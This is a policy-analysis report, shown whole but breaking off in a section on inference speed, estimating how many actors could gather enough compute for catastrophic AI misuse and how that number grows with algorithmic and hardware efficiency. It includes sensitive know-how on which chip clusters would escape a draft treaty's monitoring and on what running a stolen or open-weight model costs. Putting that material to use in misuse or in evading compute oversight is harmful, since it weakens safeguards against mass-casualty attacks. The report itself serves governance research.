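# How many actors could access enough compute for catastrophic AI misuse, and how the answer depends on algorithmic efficiency

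## What is being estimated and the quantities involved

Building a more capable AI model generally takes more computing power ("compute"). Compute comes from specialised chips that cost money, draw electricity and sit in buildings, so researchers can measure it. If causing a catastrophe with AI takes a certain amount of compute, the number of actors with access to that amount helps indicate how many could cause one. An actor is any state, company, group or person able to direct compute, whether by owning chips or renting them. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass death or damage of comparable scale, for instance with an engineered pathogen. The number of actors changes from year to year because better training methods and better chips keep lowering the price of any given capability.

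*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data, algorithms and human talent as the inputs a developer needs. It singles out compute because data, algorithms and finished models are very easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply and an inspector can count. An actor with enough chips but no competent engineers could not train a dangerous model, so a count based on compute alone overestimates how many actors could.

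### Why the number of actors matters

Suppose N actors have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each independently has probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, which gives

**yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If p is one in a thousand, the yearly risk is about 1% with 10 actors, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. When N × p is small, the risk is close to N × p, so doubling the number of actors roughly doubles the risk.

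Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this formula to model how long civilisations survive. He showed that the median time to the first catastrophe is about 0.7 / (N × p) years, or seven years for the case of 100 actors above. He counted about two actors for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a hypothetical weapon based on genetic techniques, he took a proxy from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, which listed roughly 180,000 author names with five or more publications on such techniques between 2008 and 2015. Nobody knows p to within a factor of ten, but going from two actors to 180,000 would change the result more than most disagreements about p would.

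Sotos counts only actors who have what he calls the "full stack", meaning they can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it. The number of actors with enough compute is therefore only a starting point for estimating N in the risk formula, because some of them lack the necessary skill, materials or intent.

The formula also gives every actor the same p, although actors differ. If some are much more dangerous than others, the risk is higher than the formula gives for the average p. In the extreme case, one actor who is certain to act makes the catastrophe certain. Sotos concludes that a single value of p gives the best case. That is right for differences among actors, but uncertainty about a p that they all share lowers the risk. If p is equally likely to be zero for everyone or 0.002 for everyone, the average is still 0.001, but the risk from 1,000 actors is 43%, compared with 63% when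 p is known to be 0.001.

The value of p may also change as N grows. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes this point about biological weapons in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The people now able to release a plague tend to have long training, good careers and a lot to lose, so ability and motive may go together less often than chance would predict. AI that supplies the ability would break this negative correlation, and the people who gain it might have a higher p than those who already had it. Amodei also grants what he considers the best objection, that few of the people who gain the ability may ever choose to use it.

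### Measuring compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and inference compute is the computation needed to run it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) states that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, but that only a few are needed to run it. Far more actors therefore have enough compute to run a dangerous model that somebody else trained than to train one themselves. Those who can only run a model become important when a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, or when someone steals a model's parameters.

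For language models of the usual kind, training compute follows from a short rule:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The literature often calls this the 6ND rule (N here is the number of parameters, not actors). JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the 6. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also includes a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. This takes four operations per parameter, because the computer calculates two sets of derivatives at every layer, one for the parameters and one to pass to the layer before. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes only about two operations per parameter per token.

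Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, called the active parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, counts only these when estimating training compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore comes to about 10^25 FLOP, regardless of its total number of parameters.

When a developer keeps the size of its model secret, an analyst can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The European Commission (2025) describes both this method and the one based on model size in its guidelines for providers under the EU's AI Act. In one example, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a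 second. At 50% utilisation, that makes 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission only asks providers for an estimate accurate to within 30%, which is a small error compared with others in this subject.

Analysts convert mixed fleets of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s on that measure. An H100's peak rate at 8 bits is about twice its peak rate at 16 bits, and the Commission's figure of 989 trillion is the 16-bit rate, so mixing the two conventions introduces an error of a factor of about two.

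The total also depends on which compute is counted. The Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, even data it later discards. It excludes exploratory research, failed experiments and, when a developer distils a model by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, the training of that stronger model. These exclusions may suit a legal definition, but they can mislead in a count of actors. A pioneer's final run understates the compute it used, because it also ran failed experiments. An imitator who distils somebody else's model may need far less compute than the pioneer's final run.

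### The cost of a capability and the count of actors

The estimate starts from a compute threshold, C0, which is the training compute needed to reach a dangerous capability today. Converting C0 into a price requires three more quantities.

- p0 is the number of FLOP that one dollar buys today (no relation to the probability p above).
- a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained per FLOP of training. If a is 3, matching an existing capability takes a third as much compute each year.
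- h is the yearly gain in hardware price-performance, the FLOP that one dollar buys.

After t years the capability takes C0 / a^t FLOP, and a dollar buys p0 × h^t of them. Dividing one by the other gives

**cost after t years = C0 / (p0 × a^t × h^t)**

and the count follows directly:

**N(t) = the number of actors whose budget exceeds the cost after t years**

This example uses thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, which is what an H100 delivers at half its peak speed if it rents for about $1.80 an hour. It also assumes, purely for illustration, that a is 3 and h is 1.4. The cost then falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, or 74 over three years.

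| Threshold today | H100s for a 90-day run today | Cost today | Cost after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 260 | $1 million | $13,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,600 | $10 million | $135,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 26,000 | $100 million | $1.35 million |

On these numbers, the hardest capability in the table would cost about as much in three years as the easiest does today. The result is very sensitive to a, because a is raised to the power of the number of years. Barnett cites published estimates of a ranging from 3 to 60 per year, and compounded over three years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 8,000.

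An actor's budget is what it could spend on one training effort, which is usually much less than its total wealth. For an actor that owns its chips, it is easier to check whether its effective compute, in FLOP, exceeds C0. Effective compute is the physical compute the actor can gather multiplied by a^t, the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference date. A state may also be able to requisition its companies' chips, in which case whether it counts as one actor or several depends on who would make the decision.

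C0 needs a date. If a developer first reached some capability in 2023 with 10^25 FLOP, that figure is the threshold for 2023. At an a of 3, the same capability would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026, so using 10^25 as the 2026 threshold would overstate the compute needed by a factor of 27. A legal threshold fixed in FLOP has the same weakness, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time.

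How fast the number of actors rises depends on how their budgets are distributed as well as on the price of enough compute. A tenfold fall in cost adds no actors if none has a budget between the old price and the new one, but it adds thousands if it lets ordinary firms afford the compute.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The reasoning behind this formula comes largely from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). In the paper, hardware price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much model performance those operations produce. Progress in either one therefore raises the performance that a given budget can buy.

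The same movement lowers the investment needed for a fixed level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raises the performance attainable for a fixed investment, which they call the performance effect. In their plainest example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Another example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The cost formula above expresses the access effect with constant yearly rates, whereas Pilz and colleagues don't specify the rates and describe their curves as conceptual.

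*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) traces access to a "Capability X" across three groups of actors. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as big firms that build AI into their products or small developers on a limited budget, can afford significant training runs but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. At the start, nobody can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investors get there first, then the secondary actors, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then, the performance effect has taken the large investors well past Capability X. The paper calls the time between the leaders reaching Capability X and everyone else reaching it a "critical period", in which governments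 and leading developers can prepare defences.

The count, N, therefore starts at or very near zero, and the first actors to enter it are the leading developers, who are already known. A dangerous capability can spread widely while these developers keep their lead, so their lead is not evidence that N is low.

Pilz and colleagues begin with three simplifying assumptions and later relax each one. They hold every actor's budget constant, although spending by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors. They assume that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, although leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. They also assume that actors can use only models they trained themselves, which leaves out paid access, released weights and theft.

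"Performance" in their model is a technical score such as prediction error, while a capability is something an AI system can do in the world. Capabilities can appear abruptly even when the score improves gradually. Researchers mostly measure algorithmic progress on scores and benchmarks, so using such a rate for *a* in the cost formula means guessing that it also applies to the capabilities that make a system dangerous.

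### What researchers have counted so far

There appears to be no published study that directly counts how many actors could reach a compute threshold for catastrophic misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open the closely related question of whether the US government can prevent uncooperative foreign actors from gaining enough compute to have dangerous models.

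The closest available figures count models rather than actors. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. In a separate projection, Epoch AI names xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and extrapolates to around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These counts can overstate or understate the number of actors, since one company may release several models and an actor with ample compute may never have announced any. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) comes a little closer because it also counts organisations, estimating that 29 of them had produced 56 models trained with more compute than GPT-3. But GPT-3 took only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the lowest threshold in the table, and the estimate leaves out organisations that could have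 trained such a model but didn't.

Research on harm has a matching gap. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) starts from historical cases of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns and simulates the compute needed to repeat them with small open models. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, would exceed his upper estimates for every campaign he studied. This links compute to harm, but the harms are far below mass death, and the compute is for running existing models. For catastrophic misuse, an analyst has to take the threshold from one body of work and the budgets and rates of progress from others, which mostly addressed different questions.

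## Setting the training-compute threshold

Nobody has measured how much training compute it takes to produce a model that could help cause a catastrophe. Analysts therefore have to take a value for C0 from a source made for another purpose, such as a law, a developer's safety tests, a theory of human-level AI or a draft treaty. These sources give figures from 10^21 to 10^38 FLOP.

The value of C0 also depends on which models count as dangerous. Barnett includes models that can cause catastrophic harm directly, models that can substantially help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. Under that definition, C0 is the compute used to train the weakest model that a competent attacker could turn into a dangerous one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can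 raise capabilities by the same amount as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. If a model needed 10^25 FLOP to be dangerous without these improvements, 5 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP might be enough with them.

### Legal thresholds

The best-known thresholds come from government regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

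President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in state law. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe how California's legislature wrote it into a bill, SB 1047, and later added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. At the price assumed in the worked example, 10^18 FLOP per dollar, 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, so the two conditions were nearly equivalent. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, but California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses 10^26 without the cost condition.

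Heim and Koessler explain both thresholds by comparing them with the most advanced models of July 2024, which had been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU threshold covered these models, while the US threshold covered only larger ones, and no developer had officially reported training one. The AI Act makes this connection explicit by defining "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

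Regulators have a good reason to look at the frontier, since a model larger than any before it may have abilities that nobody predicted. But this reasoning does not estimate what an attack would require, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP may not separate harmful models from harmless ones.

For this reason, Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold only as an initial filter to select models for closer testing, as do Pistillo and colleagues. The AI Act partly works this way. A provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

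Regulators may also move a legal threshold for reasons unrelated to danger. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. However, better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring smaller developers over the threshold, and a regulator might raise it to spare them the paperwork. An analyst who used the legal threshold as C0 would then count fewer actors, even though no actor had become less capable of causing harm.

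### Models that developers have designated dangerous

Developers' own safety tests measure something much closer to the harm in question. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, defines two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches High if it would meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background create a known threat.

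OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. An analyst could set C0 to the training compute of the first model to reach the relevant level.

There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders can only extrapolate. Heim and Koessler put the frontier of July 2024 at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and report that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring the frontier to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. This is a rough estimate, and the training compute of any particular leading model could easily fall outside the range.

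The designations are also cautious judgements. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The designations also depend on where each company sets its threshold. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An analyst worried about states or large terrorist groups might use Mythos 5 to set C0, while one who followed Anthropic's threshold would wait for a later model.

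Even with perfect information about compute, this method would probably set the threshold too high. A leading developer trains a large model to be good at many things and has little reason to find the smallest model that could reach High in biology. The compute used to train the first designated model was enough, but somebody aiming only at the dangerous capability might need much less.

### The cheapest open-weight model with the same capability

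One way to correct for this is to look for the open-weight model that matches the designated model's dangerous capability with the least training compute. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the model's size and often the amount of training data, so an outsider can calculate the compute with the 6ND rule.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good example. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens. The calculation is

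**6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

We can check this result against the chip time DeepSeek reported, which was about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, that much chip time would deliver 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The two methods agree if the chips achieved about 35% of that peak, which is plausible for a large training run.

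*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. It gives about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, training DeepSeek-V3 would cost $3.3 million. The run would occupy about 860 H100s for 90 days.

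None of this shows that DeepSeek-V3 is dangerous. Before using 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP as C0, an analyst would need evidence that the model matches a designated model on the capability that led to the designation. Similar scores on general benchmarks would not be enough, because two models can do equally well on mathematics and programming while one is much better at helping with laboratory work. Developers also tend to keep the details of their biological tests private, so the comparison is hard for outsiders to make.

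If the developer distilled a stronger model, the 6ND figure also leaves out the compute used to train that model, so an actor without access to the stronger model might need more.

The calculation above also covers only the main training run. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning and similar work usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Reasoning models have since made this stage more important, but it still seems likely that an attacker could modify an open-weight model with a small fraction of the compute used to train it. Such an attacker would need only enough compute to adapt and run the model, rather than C0.

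### Theoretical estimates of human-level AI

Two lines of research have tried to predict how much compute advanced AI will require. They give very different answers, and both concern general human-level ability rather than the ability to cause a catastrophe.

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) introduce the Direct Approach in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model is at least as competent as the human. A model's "k-performance" is the average amount of output an expert needs to see to tell the two apart. A model whose k-performance on scientific writing exceeds the length of a typical paper could write whole papers that pass as a scientist's.

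To turn this into FLOP, Barnett and Besiroglu use a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It predicts a language model's error per token from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

**error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

E represents the unpredictability of human text, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the gap between the model and a perfect imitator, and this gap shrinks as N and D grow. It also measures how much evidence each token gives to a judge who is trying to work out whether a human wrote the text. A judge who used all of this evidence would need about 1.76 / gap tokens to become 90% confident. Human judges use the evidence less well, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a "slowdown factor":

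**k-performance ≈ slowdown factor × 1.76 / gap**

Epoch AI published a version of this model with default values. The median for the required k-performance is about 21,000 tokens, several times the length of an average scientific paper, and the median slowdown factor is 53. The formula then gives a gap of 0.0044. With Epoch AI's values for the scaling law, the language model that reaches this gap with the least training compute has about 1.8 × 10^15 parameters and is trained on 4.7 × 10^18 tokens. By the 6ND rule, training it would take 5 × 10^34 FLOP, or roughly 10^35.

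This is an upper bound, because a model might be able to automate scientific research long before it could imitate a scientist perfectly, much as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without playing like one. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" and adjusts for this by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP by five-sevenths, which lowers 10^35 FLOP to about 10^32.

The result is also extremely sensitive to its inputs. With Epoch AI's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the compute rises with roughly the 6.5th power of the required k-performance and falls with the same power of the slowdown factor, so halving the slowdown factor multiplies the compute by about 90. Epoch AI took its range for the factor from an internal poll, with a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the compute by nearly ten orders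 of magnitude.

Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* reports that its authors had a similar experience with Epoch AI's interactive version, where values that seemed reasonable to them produced completely different forecasts. It also mentions that Epoch AI later tried to replicate the scaling law and found inconsistencies in the published data.

If the threshold C0 were 10^35 FLOP, no actor could reach it without better algorithms or very different hardware. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the run would cost $10^17, more than 800 times the output of the world economy in 2023. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that delays within and between chips would limit a training run on current hardware to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, regardless of budget.

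The other line of research starts from the human brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses a central estimate of about 10^15 FLOP per second for the computation a brain performs. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a brain would perform

**10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP**

by early middle age. If training a model were as efficient as growing up, 10^24 FLOP would produce an AI with the abilities of an adult.

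But a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a model's training usually starts from random numbers. Some direct evidence also counts against the figure. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and none of them could do everything a human adult can.

Cotra considers six biological comparisons and puts the most weight on a group that implies much higher requirements. For this group, she starts with a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, and has around 3 × 10^14 parameters. She then uses a scaling law to estimate how much training it would need.

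The answer depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before it becomes clear whether it did well. A model predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one running a company might not get it for years. Cotra considers horizons from one second to several years plausible, so her median estimates range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

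C0 could be higher or lower than these figures. A model could give useful help with a pathogen while being worse than most adults at ordinary work, which would lower the threshold for misuse. But most adults could not build a biological weapon, so a model with average human abilities might not be dangerous in this way. The theoretical estimates are perhaps most useful as a reminder that the number of actors could be zero if the capability turned out to be very difficult to achieve.

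### Limits in proposed treaties

Researchers who want to restrict AI development by treaty have to decide how much training is safe to allow. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have published one of the most detailed draft agreements. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to modify a model that existed before the agreement.

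The paper sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP because it expects models trained with less compute not to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025, and because this level leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The threshold is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The paper would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

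The limit on modifying older models is needed because developers have already released the weights of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A treaty cannot stop people from using these models, but it might still stop them from making large improvements to them.

The limits also had to be enforceable. The draft would require governments to monitor every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their 8-bit peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the lower limit easily, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. Scher and colleagues would consider a lower limit on cluster size, but they expect smaller clusters to be harder for inspectors to find.

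The limit of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately too low as a value for C0. It was chosen to give confidence that no model below it is dangerous, even though the ban will also cover many harmless models. The proposal is mainly concerned with the development of AI much smarter than humans, although it argues that the agreement would also reduce misuse. Using 10^24 as a best estimate would probably count too many actors, but there is good reason to use it for a cautious upper limit on the count.

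*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several other proposals to regulate models above a certain amount of training compute, with thresholds that differ by up to a factor of 10,000. Miotti and Wasil propose 10^21 FLOP, Bilge 10^23, Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight more recent proposals, of which only four specify thresholds. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit for a complete ban, 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set it at 10^25. Miotti and Aguirre, in separate proposals, would set it at 10^27 and start regulation at 10^25. Proposals bearing Miotti's name therefore start regulation at levels that differ by a factor of 10,000, which suggests that little evidence supports the choice of these numbers.

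### Specialised biological models

All the figures so far apply to general-purpose models, except the lower threshold in the American executive order. Biologists also use narrower AI tools, such as those that predict protein structures or design new proteins. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* distinguishes the risks from the two kinds of system. A chatbot might help a novice make a pathogen that experts already know how to make, while a biological tool might help an expert design one that is deadlier or more transmissible than any known pathogen.

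According to Heim and Koessler, biological tools generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would miss almost all of them. Even the executive order's threshold of 10^23 FLOP covered very few. Halstead found three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it (xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica), while Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that only one did. Both counts date from around 2024.

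A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because compute is a poor guide to what these tools can do. For large language models, researchers have shown that more compute reliably reduces prediction error over many orders of magnitude. The evidence for a similar relationship in biological tools is limited, and Heim and Koessler think data quality matters much more than compute. The tools also have very different uses. A small model that predicts whether a virus could evade a vaccine might be far more dangerous than a large one that predicts how proteins fold.

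A count based on compute would also include a very large number of actors. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs $100,000, which many university departments could afford, and needs only 26 H100s for 90 days. Halstead points out that research groups in many countries already develop such tools and that most of the leading ones are free to download. An attacker who can download a suitable tool doesn't have to pay to train one.

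Expertise may limit the number of dangerous actors more than compute does. Halstead thinks novices are unlikely to use the current tools successfully, since this takes scientific knowledge and programming skill. He adds that a general-purpose model could eventually supply both by choosing the right tool, running it and explaining the results in plain language. An attacker without training would then need both a biological tool and a capable general-purpose model, so C0 for the general-purpose model would become relevant again.

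An estimate for biological misuse therefore needs two parts. For general-purpose models, an analyst can use a compute threshold. For specialised tools, it makes more sense to examine what each tool can do and who has both access to it and the skill to use it. Halstead recommends that governments begin by regularly reviewing the published literature, which would avoid the danger of designing a new virus to test a tool.

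### Comparing the figures

The table below gathers the main figures, with the chief reason to doubt each as a value for C0.

| Source of the figure | Training compute (FLOP) | Main fault as a value for C0 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Reflects the leading models of 2024 |
| US order of 2023 and California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Reflects models beyond the 2024 frontier |
| US order of 2023, biological models | 10^23 | Compute is a poor guide to danger |
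| Leading models of mid-2026, as a stand-in for those designated High or Critical | Unpublished, perhaps 10^26 to 10^27 | Rests on extrapolation |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No evidence that it matches a designated model |
| Direct Approach | 10^35, or 10^32 after Epoch AI's adjustment | Upper bound for human-level ability |
| Computation of a brain over 32 years | 10^24 | Ignores what evolution contributed |
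| Cotra's preferred comparisons | 10^31 to 10^38 | Concern human-level ability |
| Scher and colleagues' ban | 10^24 | Deliberately low |
| Other treaty proposals | 10^21 to 10^27 | Little evidence behind the choice |

The figures span 17 orders of magnitude. Most of this spread comes from the Direct Approach and the comparisons with the brain. Without them, the figures range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. Those below 10^24 come either from the rule for biological models or from treaty proposals that would regulate models long before anyone considered them dangerous.

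The worked example therefore uses thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The first is the most training compute that Scher and colleagues would allow, and is just under what DeepSeek-V3 used. The second is the EU's threshold. The third is the US threshold, and may also be close to what the smaller leading models of 2026 used. Many companies could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, but far fewer could afford one of 10^26, so the choice of threshold greatly affects the number of actors counted.

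The true value could still lie outside this range. If the first model able to help a novice build a biological weapon took 10^27 FLOP to train, and no cheaper model could match it, training one would cost $1 billion. If an attacker could get the same help by modifying a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, training that model would cost $100,000. The example also treats all three thresholds as current, although several of the underlying figures date from 2024 or 2025.

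## Estimating the compute needed to run a dangerous model

The thresholds of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP apply to an actor who trains a model from scratch. Someone who gets hold of a finished model pays only for the text that the model reads and writes. For a model with N active parameters that is trained on D tokens and later processes T more, the usual rules for training and inference compute give

**training compute / inference compute ≈ 6ND / 2NT = 3D / T**

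The number of tokens at which inference takes as much compute as training doesn't depend on the model's size. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a user would have to process about 44 trillion to use as much compute as the main training run. Processing a million tokens, enough for several long books, takes 7.4 × 10^16 FLOP, which costs about seven cents at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The real cost may be several times higher, since chips often run models at well under half their peak speed and very long inputs require extra computation that the rule leaves out, but it is still trivial compared with the $3.3 million for training.

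An actor can pay a developer for access to a model, which requires no chips, but the developer can monitor and close the account. An actor could instead download an open-weight model or steal a closed one. Copying is quick in either case. Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at about 1 TB, which a gigabit internet connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

### Fitting the model into memory

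A chip can only work quickly on parameters held in its own memory, so anyone who wants to run a large model needs enough memory for all of it. An H100 has 80 GB. A 1 TB model therefore needs

**1,000 GB / 80 GB = 12.5, or 13 chips**

Barnett's figure predates Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that describes the model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. How much memory that takes depends on the precision at which the parameters are stored:

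**memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter / 8**

This formula uses the total number of parameters, even for a mixture-of-experts model, because the model might use any of them to generate the next token. Developers have traditionally used 16 bits per parameter. Quantization stores the parameters at lower precision, usually 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. The table shows the memory needed at each precision and the smallest number of 80 GB chips that could hold the model.

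| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 30 billion parameters | 60 GB, 1 chip | 30 GB, 1 chip | 15 GB, 1 chip |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 1.34 TB, 17 chips | 671 GB, 9 chips | 336 GB, 5 chips |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB, 70 chips | 2.8 TB, 35 chips | 1.4 TB, 18 chips |

Only the last column matters for Kimi K3 because, according to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit parameters from the fine-tuning stage onwards. Users therefore get the fourfold saving without compressing the model themselves, but they can't get it a second time. Going below 4 bits would probably reduce accuracy more.

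The chip counts are minimums because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous conversations. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving Kimi K3. That advice is for businesses with many customers, and a single attacker could manage with far fewer. Moonshot's page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible, although Thunder Compute claims that no single server can hold the model. Eight B300s have over 2 TB of memory combined.

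Renting 18 H100s would cost about $32 an hour, or $23,000 for a month, at the $1.80 per GPU-hour assumed in the worked example. Buying them would cost around $560,000 at 2025 prices. By comparison, a 90-day training run needs 260 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP and 26,000 to reach 10^26.

These numbers are a problem for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, which is enough for a 1 TB model but slightly too little for Kimi K3. If the limit applied to computing speed, a cluster of B300s could stay below it and still hold Kimi K3, because B300s have more memory relative to their speed. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, and would therefore focus on preventing anyone from training one.

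### Speed

To write one token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. For a single user, this usually limits the speed more than the arithmetic does:

**maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / size of the active parameters**

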